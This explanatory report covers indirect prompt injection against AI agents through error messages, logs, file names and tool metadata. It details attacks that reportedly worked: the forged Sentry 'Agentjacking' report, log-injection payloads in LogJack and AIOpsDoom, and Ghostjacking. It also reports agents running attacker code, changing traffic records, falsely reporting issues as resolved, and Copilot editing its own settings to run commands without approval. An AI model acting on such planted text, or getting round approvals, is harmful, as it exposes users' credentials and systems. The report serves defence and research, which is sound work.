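# Overlooked input channels for hijacking AI agents: errors, logs, file names, titles, tool descriptions and metadata

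## How text reaches an agent and who can write it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command shell, a web browser or an e-mail account. It runs commands, edits files and sends messages itself, sometimes taking hundreds of actions before it reports back to a person. It chooses each action based on the text it receives, and its user wrote very little of that text. Error messages, log lines, file names, the titles of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) and the descriptions of the agent's own tools all reach the model, and outsiders can write to many of them. If an outsider plants an instruction in one of these places and the agent carries it out, the outsider has hijacked the agent. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection.

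Web pages, e-mails and shared documents are the familiar channels for hijacking agents, because developers expect them to contain text from strangers. Error messages and folder names look computer-generated, so it is easy to forget that a person may have chosen the words.

### The loop

A model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs the tool calls it generates and returns the results. The context is all the text the model receives at each step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents, step by step, the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

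Codex starts from a list of messages. Each message has a role that sets how much weight it should have. From most weight to least, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. A server converts the list and the descriptions of the available tools into one sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then continues the sequence. If it produces a message for the user, the turn ends. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the list and queries the model again with everything so far.

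Each new prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the old one. This saves computation, and it also means that a sentence added at the second step is still in the context at the twentieth. Codex replaces the list with a shorter substitute only when the list passes a set length.

### One debugging request

Suppose a developer opens Codex in a project folder, with an error tracker connected, and types one line asking it to find out why the checkout test fails.

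The developer's line comes last in the context, after a good deal of other text. The context opens with a system message, the tool definitions and OpenAI's standing instructions for the model. Whoever built a tool wrote its definition, which has a name, a description and usually a description of each parameter. A message about file permissions comes next, followed by any instructions from the developer's settings, more instructions that Codex gathers from several sources, and a short note naming the current folder and the command shell.

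The harness runs the test at the model's request. The output contains test and file names, log lines, an error message and whatever the program printed from its input. Codex stores all this as one string, so no boundary separates the test runner's text from a customer's name that the program printed.

With that output in its context, the model searches the error tracker for similar failures. The results add report titles, error messages and perhaps the web address a visitor had open when the page crashed. The model then looks up recent changes to the checkout code, which adds commit messages, a branch name and a pull request title. Finally, it edits a file, runs the test again and writes its answer. By then the context holds a dozen or more fields (named slots such as a log message or a file name), and the developer typed only one of them.

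### The Model Context Protocol

The error tracker in this example would probably connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. By July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application, such as a coding agent, that runs a separate client for each server. Each server offers some tools or data. The client requests a server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and parameters. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the server and passes back the result. Servers can change their tool lists later. They should not be able to see the whole conversation or one another,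 but this isolation does little to protect the model, because the host combines material from all of them.

The standard doesn't specify how much of this material the model receives. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary implementations as putting full tool definitions and outputs into the context. In a newer design, the model writes a program that calls the tools in a separate environment, and only the program's final result comes back, which keeps many fields out of the context. If the program fails, however, the error details also come back, and the model uses them to write its next version.

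### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is older than most agents. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), a company called Preamble made the first private report of the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" that September. At that stage the attacker was usually the user, who typed something that overrode the developer's instructions.

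*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions sit in material the agent reads as it works and the user types nothing unusual. The paper demonstrated the attack on code-completion tools, purpose-built test applications and Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. An attacker could leave text where a search would find it, send it by email, trick a user into pasting it, or plant a short instruction that made the model fetch a longer one. In Bing Chat's browser sidebar, text on a page worked even when the user could not see it. The products have changed a great deal since then, but the paper's central argument still holds. Once an application feeds retrieved text to a model, handling that text is much like running untrusted code.

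The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on which tools the agent can call. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant gains an interview if the model can only score CVs, but if it can also call other tools, it is sensible to assume that the applicant has direct access to them.

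### Why role markers do not hold

Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation, because a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem for language models.

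Role markers are the intended substitute. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's rules for model behaviour, gives tool results and quoted text "No Authority", which means the model may use them as information but should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied why prompt injection works by examining the internal activity of four models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B). They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the marker from that activity. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only the markers' effect. The researchers then put user-style text from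 200 real conversations inside tool markers, roughly as happens when a planted command arrives in a tool result. The probe gave the user role an average probability of 76–88%, and the tool role never more than 20%, which suggests that the markers did not determine which role the models internally assigned to the text.

A further experiment linked this misreading to behaviour. The team hid the same command, to send a private file to an outside server, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most. This is a correlation, and the wording may also affect obedience in other ways. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger models might distinguish roles better.

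Training helps against familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues tried a standard fake user command on OpenAI models, including o4-mini and the GPT-5 family. It worked in 0–2% of trials on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. They attribute the resistance to memorised attack patterns and expect new phrasings to get past it.

### Three questions about a field

Each field raises three separate questions: who should write it, who can write it, and how much weight the model gives it. Documentation usually names the intended writer. Finding every possible writer requires tracing the text back through each program that copied it. Measuring the weight requires experiments, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that it varies with the phrasing as well as the model.

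In the debugging example, the error message's intended writer is the programmer who wrote the line that raises the error. But programmers often quote the offending input in such messages, so an error about an invalid postcode may end with whatever the customer typed into the postcode box. On a public website, anyone can therefore write part of the message. The message also carries weight, because the harness returns errors so that they will change what the model does next. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that clients should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. Felendler and colleagues note that harnesses commonly pass such messages on verbatim, and they call the result an "implicit control channel".

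Developers overlook a channel when they assume that only its intended writer can write to it. For example, coding agents received a forged error report through Sentry, an error-tracking service, and followed its instructions.

The role label on a message does not establish who wrote the text either. Codex puts the name of the current folder in a message with the user role. The user normally chooses that folder, but the standard tool for copying a code repository names the new folder after the repository by default, so the repository's owner may have chosen the name. A folder name has little room for an instruction, and the example matters mainly because it shows that the label records where the harness put the text. OpenAI's definition of the user role covers input from end users, but also describes the role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

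In a March 2026 post on how servers label their tools, the protocol's maintainers observed that most clients treat a whole server as trustworthy once it is installed and distinguish no further (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even if an honest company runs the error tracker, its reports still contain text from the public. The maintainers consider the risk across the whole session, because a tool that reads outside text becomes dangerous mainly when another tool in the same session can reach private data or send it away.

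### The cases and their evidence

These cases come from public accounts that identify which field carried the planted text and who could write to it. Most involve channels other than the main text of a web page, e-mail or document that the user asked the agent to read. The accounts differ a good deal in what they can establish.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The attacks were planted in places an attacker could plausibly control, such as code comments, configuration files and the "review" field of a tool result. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The researchers call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants could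 read the conversation before writing their attacks. The figures may still be too low, because the denominator includes every failed draft and, in most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed it.

A researcher's demonstration shows that a route existed in a particular product on a particular date. It doesn't show how often the attack succeeds, and the researcher may have tried many times. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger published one such report a day, on products that included Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how one planted instruction led Copilot to edit its own settings so that it could run further commands without asking. Some vendors had fixed the flaws by the time he published, but others had let 90 or 120 days pass without a fix.

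A vendor advisory differs from other evidence because the company with the most to lose has accepted that the flaw is real. It usually lists the affected product and the fix. Rijo cites a catalogued case from June 2025 in which a single crafted e-mail could extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. Such an entry does not show that anyone exploited the flaw.

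Only an attack on people who never agreed to a test shows that an attacker thought a route was worth using. Investigators usually have to reconstruct the attack from logs, and they may never recover the full context or the model version. The date and version matter just as much for the other kinds of evidence, because a single harness update can open or close a channel.

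## A forged error report in Sentry that coding agents obeyed

The forged Sentry report comes from an unusually large demonstration by researchers. On 9 June 2026 Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, described an attack it called "Agentjacking", in which a stranger could run code on a developer's computer by sending a fake error report to Sentry. According to Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break into any system, and the developer only has to ask a coding agent to look into recent errors.

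### A key that is public by design

Sentry's customers add a small piece of its software to their websites and apps. When something crashes, that software sends Sentry an error report, which Sentry calls an event. The event contains the error message, a list of the functions that were running and some details of the visitor's session. The software also includes a Data Source Name (DSN), a single line that combines an address and a key and identifies the project the event belongs to.

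On a website, this software runs in the visitor's browser, so anyone who opens the page's source can copy the key. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says the keys are safe to keep public because they allow people to submit new events but not to read anything. It also says that a stranger could send an organisation events "with any information they want", but describes this as rare. Customers can block particular internet addresses or replace the key. A Sentry help page says that a visible key is not a security vulnerability.

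That was reasonable while people were the ones reading the reports. In *How does Sentry prevent spammers?*, an older thread on Sentry's forum, someone who appears to be on Sentry's staff replied that nothing can automatically prevent misuse of a key, but that they hadn't heard of it causing a practical problem. They considered genuine crashes that nobody cared about a bigger nuisance. A forged report might clutter a dashboard or waste an afternoon, but a developer who found an unfamiliar command in one would probably wonder where it came from before running it.

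Sentry's MCP server now lets a coding agent fetch the same events. Strangers can still write to the same fields, but the agent usually has a command shell, so it can run a command seconds after reading it.

An audit by the security company Snyk (2026) gave some warning of this on 15 February 2026, when it flagged an add-on that fetched Sentry events for agents, because messages and other user-generated text in the events could carry instructions. Sentry had also considered prompt injection, but mainly in what the agent sends to the server. Sentry's *Security*, a document about the MCP server that predates Tenet's disclosure, lists checks on this input, such as whether a web address belongs to an expected domain. Its section on prompt injection does not deal with the text of the events that the server sends back. It correctly notes that the server's tools do not execute commands supplied by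 users, but this gives little protection when the agent has its own shell.

### From error report to command

The Hacker News (2026) describes the attack chain that Tenet researchers Ron Bobrov, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran built. They copied the key from a website's code and used it to send Sentry a single event, which Sentry could not distinguish from a real crash.

The researchers put their text in the error message and in the names of the event's "context" entries. Each entry is a named value that describes the circumstances of a crash, such as the type of device. Programmers normally choose these names, so a stranger's text would be unexpected there, but anyone with the key can set both the names and the values.

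In both fields the researchers used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, tables and blocks of code. When a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, the agent requested them from the MCP server, which returned the forged event as a structured report. The planted headings matched those in Sentry's own template, so a false "Resolution" section appeared to be Sentry's advice. It recommended a diagnostic command that downloaded a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript software, and ran it with all the rights of the developer's account.

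The developer's request made the attack easier. Many planted instructions are unrelated to the agent's task, which makes them easier for the model to recognize as suspicious. Here the developer had asked for a fix, and running a diagnostic tool is a normal step towards one.

Tenet wrote the package for the test. According to HEAL Security, the package checked environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys), measured the size of configuration files for cloud services, and sent a summary to Tenet's server. A criminal's package could have copied the secrets themselves, including cloud keys and credentials for private code.

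### What the figures count

Tenet reported 2,388 exposed organisations, an 85% success rate and more than 100 agents that acted on forged errors. Each number measures something different.

The 2,388 are organisations with a public key that would accept a forged event. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Agentjacking* that Tenet found them through passive reconnaissance and that 71 rank among the world's million most popular websites. But any site that runs Sentry's software in the browser publishes a key, so the count partly reflects how hard Tenet looked. The attack also requires someone at the organisation to have connected an agent to Sentry, and that agent must be able to run commands. Nobody has reported how many of the 2,388 meet both conditions.

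The hundred-odd agents are better evidence because they ran the command. Tenet Security reports confirmed cases at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports more than 100 organisations, which may be a different count, since one company can run several agents.

The 85% is the hardest figure to interpret, because the accounts disagree about what it is a percentage of. The Hacker News says that Tenet tested more than 100 organisations and succeeded 85% of the time, but in Tenet's own summary the hundred is the number of agents that acted. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) applies the 85% to Claude Code alone, while Vaughan applies it to Claude Code, Cursor and Codex together.

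The 85% success rate probably comes from runs that Tenet's researchers could observe directly. Tenet's package reported back only when it ran, so Tenet's server would have received nothing whether an agent read the forged event and ignored it or never read it. To calculate a success rate, Tenet needed to know how many agents had read the event and ignored it. If so, the 85% is how often an agent obeyed after reading the forged report, not the chance of success against a randomly chosen Sentry customer. The headline of Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026) nevertheless puts "2,388 orgs" beside "85% hit rate", as if the rate applied to those organizations.

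The rate is also far higher than those in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. Much of the gap could come from how Tenet counted attempts, since it presumably left out failed drafts and measured a forged report it had already refined.

Hackread reports that Tenet tested Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI Codex on Windows, macOS and automated cloud pipelines, but it gives no model versions. This is a serious gap because Cursor can run models from several companies. Hackread also says the validation period ended on 17 June, eight days after the date on Tenet's post, so Tenet seems to have continued testing after publishing.

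It is unclear whether the organisations agreed to Tenet's test beforehand. Propelex, another security vendor, calls them consenting organisations, while Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* calls them real-world targets. HEAL Security reports that the package labelled its traffic as a security scan for responsible disclosure, which would be most useful to a security team that was not expecting the traffic. If the organisations did agree, someone may have prompted the agents for the test. If they did not, the hundred cases show developers handing Sentry errors to agents in their ordinary work, but Tenet also ran its code on strangers' machines to find that out.

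Tenet has a commercial interest in the result. It raised $6 million to launch a system that predicts and blocks harmful actions by agents, according to the OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026). In its post, Tenet concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is "at the agent's runtime", which is where a product of that kind works. The figures depend on Tenet's word, but the mechanism doesn't, since Sentry documents the public key and the open intake of events.

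### Why security tools raised no alarm

The attacker sends the forged event to Sentry without going through the target company's network, so a firewall in front of the company's website can't inspect it. The agent later retrieves the event over a connection that the developer set up on purpose.

Companies also install endpoint detection software on their laptops to watch for suspicious programs. Vaughan explains that in this attack the software would register a terminal starting an ordinary JavaScript process, which happens all day on a developer's machine. Identity checks also pass, because the command runs under the developer's own account. Tenet calls this an "Authorized Intent Chain", meaning that every step is permitted and only the overall result is harmful.

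The title of Tenet's post also claims that "nothing catches it", which is an overstatement. According to Vaughan, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks network access. A command there could not send data out and should not be able to download the package either. Hackread includes Codex among the products on which the attack worked, so presumably Tenet's tests used looser settings or somebody approved the command.

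Such protections are easy to get slightly wrong, as Vaughan's own suggested settings show. One example blocks all network traffic except to a short list of destinations, but the list includes the npm registry, as it would for many JavaScript projects, so the agent could still download the attacker's package. Another runs a script before each call to Sentry to search for suspicious commands. The script can only inspect the agent's query at that point, because the planted text arrives later, in Sentry's reply.

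Asking the developer to approve each command is a more direct barrier, but only if the developer reads the request. *Agentjacking* (2026), an essay from mid-June, warns that people who have to approve many actions start to do so without looking. The command in this attack also resembled a routine step in fixing a bug.

### Warnings to the agent

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when Tenet had instructed them to ignore untrusted data. According to the mid-June essay, Tenet put these warnings in detailed system prompts and in skills, which are sets of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work.

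A warning of this kind only helps if the model recognises which text it applies to. The forged section came from a tool the developer had chosen to connect, and its headings matched Sentry's, so a model could apply the rule to everything it classed as untrusted and still miss this section. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge text partly by how it is written, whatever marker surrounds it.

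These accounts do not report how often the agents obeyed with the warning in place, so "failed" could mean that the warning stopped none of the attacks or only some of them. Tenet evidently thinks such warnings have some value, because it includes one in agent-jackstop, a free set of protective settings for Cursor and Claude Code. According to Forkast, the main protection in agent-jackstop is a block on network connections to destinations the organisation has not approved. The settings also require approval for commands and prevent programs the agent starts from reading folders where developers keep credentials.

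### Who should fix it

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry did turn on a service-wide filter that blocks one specific string from Tenet's test, but an attacker can get around it by changing the wording. As of mid-June, Tenet was the only source for what Sentry had said.

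Sentry has a good argument about the intake of events. Its service has to accept whatever a crashing program produces, from devices it cannot verify. Genuine error messages often contain code, and some recommend a command to run, so no filter could reliably pick out forgeries by their content. Replacing the key achieves little, because the website immediately publishes the new one. Vaughan suggests sending browser errors through the customer's own server, which would hide the key. But an attacker could send the fake error to that server, which would forward it unless it could recognise the forgery.

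The argument is weaker for the MCP server, which Sentry also wrote. That server returned a stranger's text in a form that matched Sentry's own template. It could instead mark which words came from the event and show any Markdown in them as plain text. A model might still obey an instruction marked as a quotation, but the false "Resolution" would no longer look like Sentry's advice.

According to Vaughan, Sentry left the root cause for the companies that make models and agents to address. Tenet Security also says the flaw is in the models, and doubts that anyone can patch it. The makers of agents do control the last step, because their harness controls whether a command runs, what network access it gets and who must approve it. But the harness has no record of who wrote each part of Sentry's reply, and can't get one unless Sentry's server supplies it. A good fix would therefore need work from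 both Sentry and the makers of agents.

In the meantime, organisations using Sentry's server have to set their own limits on what an agent may retrieve and execute, according to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*. The same applies to some other services. TechSpective (2026) reported in an August interview with Tenet's Barak Sternberg that Cloudflare and Datadog use similar public write keys. An agent that debugs from cloud logs, as tested in LogJack, also reads text that outsiders can influence.

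## Cloud logs read by debugging agents

An attacker needs a copy of a public key to forge a Sentry report, but writing to a company's cloud logs can be even easier. Programs log their error messages, which often quote the input that caused them, so an attacker may only have to send the company's website a request that fails.

### How a request becomes a log entry

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues demonstrated this on a test social network in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (August 2025). The attacker asks to follow a user who doesn't exist, and the application logs an error that includes whatever name it received. If the attacker enters two English sentences about an outdated web server as the name, those sentences end up in the log. A request for a missing page can also put the attacker's text in the log, since the server records the requested address and often the page the visitor claims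 to have come from.

An outsider can't see which inputs a company logs, so the researchers wrote a tool called AIOpsDoom that tries as many as it can. It lists the pages and forms a visitor can reach, then sends malformed requests with the planted text in one field after another. On the social network, 120 requests left 29 records containing the text. The surge in errors can also trigger the alert that starts a debugging agent, so the attacker may not have to wait for an engineer to open the logs.

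A firewall may not keep the text out. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Cloudflare's recommended security rule blocks a suspicious request and then logs it word for word. Cloud storage has similar fields: *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever stores or requests a file chooses the name that appears in the records. (*Log-To-Leak* (2026) concerns the opposite direction, in which planted text makes an agent write private data to a log.)

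### A phishing link in a log summary

In December 2024, the security company Tenable found that attackers could plant instructions in logs read by Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google tool that answers questions about a customer's Google Cloud account and could summarise log entries. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes a request to a mock victim's service with an instruction in the User-Agent header, which normally identifies the visitor's browser. The text began with punctuation that seemed to end the log record, so the model read the rest as something separate. When the victim asked Gemini to explain the log entry, the summary included the attacker's phishing link. The victim could see the planted text only by expanding a section of extra details.

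Tenable also says it "should be possible" for an attacker to have Gemini look up the victim's cloud resources and put the results into a link, but does not report having done it. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity. Google paid a bounty and had fixed the problem by 5 March 2025 by no longer showing clickable links in log summaries. As described, the fix changes how answers are displayed but leaves the attacker's text in the prompt.

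### A false diagnosis

Pasquini and colleagues targeted agents that repair systems. These agents look for a cause and a fix, so the planted log text supplied a plausible cause for the errors and a repair that would let the attacker in. One version blamed missing pages on an old web server and recommended upgrading it from a package source that the attacker controlled. Others recommended going back to a software version with a known vulnerability, or weakening a security setting.

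The team tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, running each five times. The agent chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials. Another model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The more capable setup, with GPT-4.1, still chose the attacker's repair 82% of the time. OpenAI has since superseded both models.

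Standard prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, never worked in the same setting, and the agent recognised an attack in just over half of those runs. When given the false diagnosis, agents often strengthened the attacker's case by looking up the exact version of the web server and adding it to their report, which would make the repair more convincing to a human reviewer.

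### The LogJack test

In *LogJack*, independent researcher Harsh Shah (2026) tested a wider range of models and recorded the commands they tried to run. Shah ran the test on 9 and 10 April 2026, using 42 payloads stored as real resources on Amazon's cloud. The payloads fall into five categories: application logs, stored error reports, output from automated software builds, records of account activity, and logs from small on-demand programs. Ten are harmless controls. The other 32 each carry a planted command, such as one to widen an account's permissions, send data out or change a setting, and six of these run code supplied by the attacker. Some payloads openly claim to override the system, while others are disguised as ordinary repair notes and cite invented procedure numbers.

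Each agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The harness intercepted every command, so nothing took effect. Shah used three prompts. The "active" prompt told the agent it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes, and the "encouraged" prompt told it to carry out fixes directly. Shah tested each payload five times per model under each prompt, for 160 attack trials per model and prompt.

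Shah counts a hijack when the agent's first dangerous command matches the planted one word for word, and influence when the agent runs any dangerous command. All columns below except the third show results under the active prompt.

| Model | Hijack | Hijack when told not to fix | Influence | Ran attacker's code | Dangerous commands on harmless logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 29 of 30 | 44% |
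| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 29 of 30 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 22 of 30 | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 8 of 30 | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 15 of 30 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 5 of 30 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 0 of 30 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0 of 30 | 0% |

One sentence telling the agent not to execute fixes almost eliminated hijacks for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30% of trials and the attacker's code in 7 of 30. With the encouraging prompt, GPT-4o ran the attacker's code more often (28 of 30 trials), while Llama ran it less often (19 of 30). Shah does not explain Llama's drop.

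The payload's wording strongly affected the results. GPT-4o resisted an open override in all five trials but ran a disguised command with a fake procedure number in all five. Devstral also ran that kind of command and justified it by saying that the resolution was "documented in the logs".

### Hijack and influence

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 trials. Shah describes these as the model's own attempts to investigate or repair the system, shaped by what it had read. Sonnet noted an injection in 115 of the 160 trials, so noticing an attack did not reliably stop it from running dangerous commands. It ran none in 50 trials with harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text prompted the dangerous commands in the other trials.

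The same comparison gives a different result for Claude Opus 4.6. The model ran dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials and 18% of harmless ones, so its influence rate is not evidence that the attacks made it more dangerous overall. However, it copied the planted command in 8.8% of attack trials, which is evidence that the attacks influenced it. The comparison is rough for both models because the harmless logs describe different incidents from the attack logs.

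The hijack rate probably misses some successful attacks, because a planted command no longer counts as a match if the model changes a few characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro once judged a payload suspicious, removed the address it would have sent data to, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. The harness also ended each trial at the first dangerous command, so an agent that began with a risky command of its own could not go on to run the planted one.

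Llama also ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials on harmless logs, with no attacker involved. Some of these logs reported resolved incidents and listed the repair steps. Shah included them to see whether a model would repeat the repairs, which could break a working system. With the passive prompt, no model ran dangerous commands on the harmless logs.

### How far the LogJack figures reach

Shah wrote all the payloads by hand and used unvalidated text patterns to identify dangerous commands. The tools accepted any command, but commercial debugging agents, which Shah did not test, might restrict them. The published margins of error are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if the 160 trials were independent. The trials were 32 payloads repeated five times each, and GPT-4o's all-or-nothing results suggest that repeats of the same payload tend to have the same outcome.

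Sonnet 4.6's 0% in LogJack doesn't show that the model is safe from injections in logs. In August 2026 Tenet, the company behind the forged Sentry report, presented an attack called Ghostjacking at the hacker conference DEF CON. It worked 90% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*.

In that attack, Cloudflare blocks and logs a request whose User-Agent header imitates a security scanner's finding. When an engineer asks the agent to review the event, the agent acts on the fake finding by changing the records that direct the company's web and e-mail traffic, which sends visitors to the attacker. The agent then reports the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek. The attack works only if the agent has permission to change Cloudflare settings. Tenet found 48 organisations whose setup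 might be vulnerable.

Neither outlet gives the number of trials, and the harness and task differ from LogJack's. Tenet may also have tuned its text more carefully. It described a lab test in which one AI session rewrote an attack each time another session refused it, until that session complied. Shah used the same payloads for every model and did not change them after refusals.

### Guardrails that missed the payloads

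Shah also passed each tool result through commercial guardrails, without letting them block anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged 1 of the 32 attack payloads, an open override, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI flagged one payload and one harmless log. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail has no score because it doesn't inspect tool results.

According to Shah, all the guardrails caught the same payloads without the log formatting. Shah suggests that timestamps, service names and error traces make a planted command look like routine operational text. That is plausible, but the paper gives no detection rates for the bare payloads.

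Pasquini and colleagues scanned their logs one line at a time, so each input contained little besides the planted text and the error message around it. Microsoft's and Meta's detectors still missed every payload, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. The wording may therefore matter as much as the formatting, since a false diagnosis contains none of the stock phrases of prompt injection. Scanning small pieces can also miss instructions that are split across several log entries. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) split theirs this way in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* and succeeded 76.4% of the time.

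Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) report a much better detection rate in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. When they added Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails to phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, detection of attacks in log-like text rose from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless lines. But their attack text came from collections of prompts for testing whether chatbots will assist with harmful requests, and such requests stand out in a log far more than a recommended repair does. The guardrails also raised the median check time from 0.3 to 14 seconds.

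Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that guardrail bypasses are out of scope for its reward programme "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Google had paid Tenable for reporting a log injection a year earlier. It may have treated the two reports differently because Tenable had shown harm to the user of a finished product.

### Replacing the stranger's words

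AIOpsShield, a defence built by Pasquini and colleagues, does not have to recognise an attack because it removes outside text from the logs. Before the agent goes into service, the company sends a marker string through every input it can find, then searches its logs for the marker to learn which fields a stranger can write to. From then on, the software replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12" before the agent reads them. A given value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one visitor caused forty errors.

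When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. They also tested whether the agent could still do its job by running it three times on each of 12 repair and diagnosis tasks. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it. But the faults in those tasks were wrong port settings and a missing database user, so a visitor's input hardly mattered to the diagnosis. A bug that appears only when a customer enters an unusual name would be a harder test, because the label would hide the name, which the agent needs to diagnose the bug. The defence also fails for any field the company overlooks during setup.

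### Taking away the ability to act

Shah's first recommendation is to give a debugging agent only the tools it needs, because an agent that can only read logs can't widen permissions or execute an attacker's code. Telling the agent not to act protects less, as Llama's results under the passive prompt show.

Read-only agents can still mislead the people they report to. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested gpt-4o-mini as a security assistant with no tools. They planted text in logs of real attack types, such as attempts to break into a database, so a single request could contain both the attack and an instruction to play it down. A fake end-of-log marker, followed by a verdict that the activity was harmless, distorted 96% of the summaries, which left out the attack, softened it or advised that nobody needed to act. Restricting the model to prewritten answers lowered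 the rate to 38%. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never got the model to label an attack harmless, but false claims to be an administrator did so 68% of the time in the least protected setup.

An even smaller field can have a similar effect. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, studied an agent that adjusts electricity generation while a separate language model explains each action to an operator. Every demand reading has a "source" label showing where it came from. Text planted in that label made all three models tested as the explainer (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model) reveal values from earlier in their prompts, such as the assumed capacity of the grid. The study shows that an instruction in the label can work, but it provides little evidence of how often, because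 it ran one trial per combination of attack and model, and its table and chart disagree on some of the results. The team proposed fixes but did not test them.

A misleading summary can also reach an agent that has more tools. SC Media describes a Ghostjacking variant in which Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, reads a forged error and repeats the attacker's fix as its own finding. The coding agent Cursor trusts that finding and runs the attacker's command.

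### Checking commands before they run

For agents that need to make changes, Shah suggests using software to check the risk of each proposed command. The software would approve reads automatically, ask a person before any change, and block shell commands and changes to permissions. The check doesn't depend on anyone spotting the injection. Shah expects it to stop most of the attacks in LogJack but did not test this. A debugging agent without a shell would also be less useful.

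Koutidis and colleagues built a stricter version, in which the model never writes a command. It chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking an internet address, stopping a program or disabling a user, and supplies the target. Ordinary software checks that the target has the right format, then inserts it into a prepared command. An attacker who controls the model's answer can still influence the action and its target, but can't add a new command.

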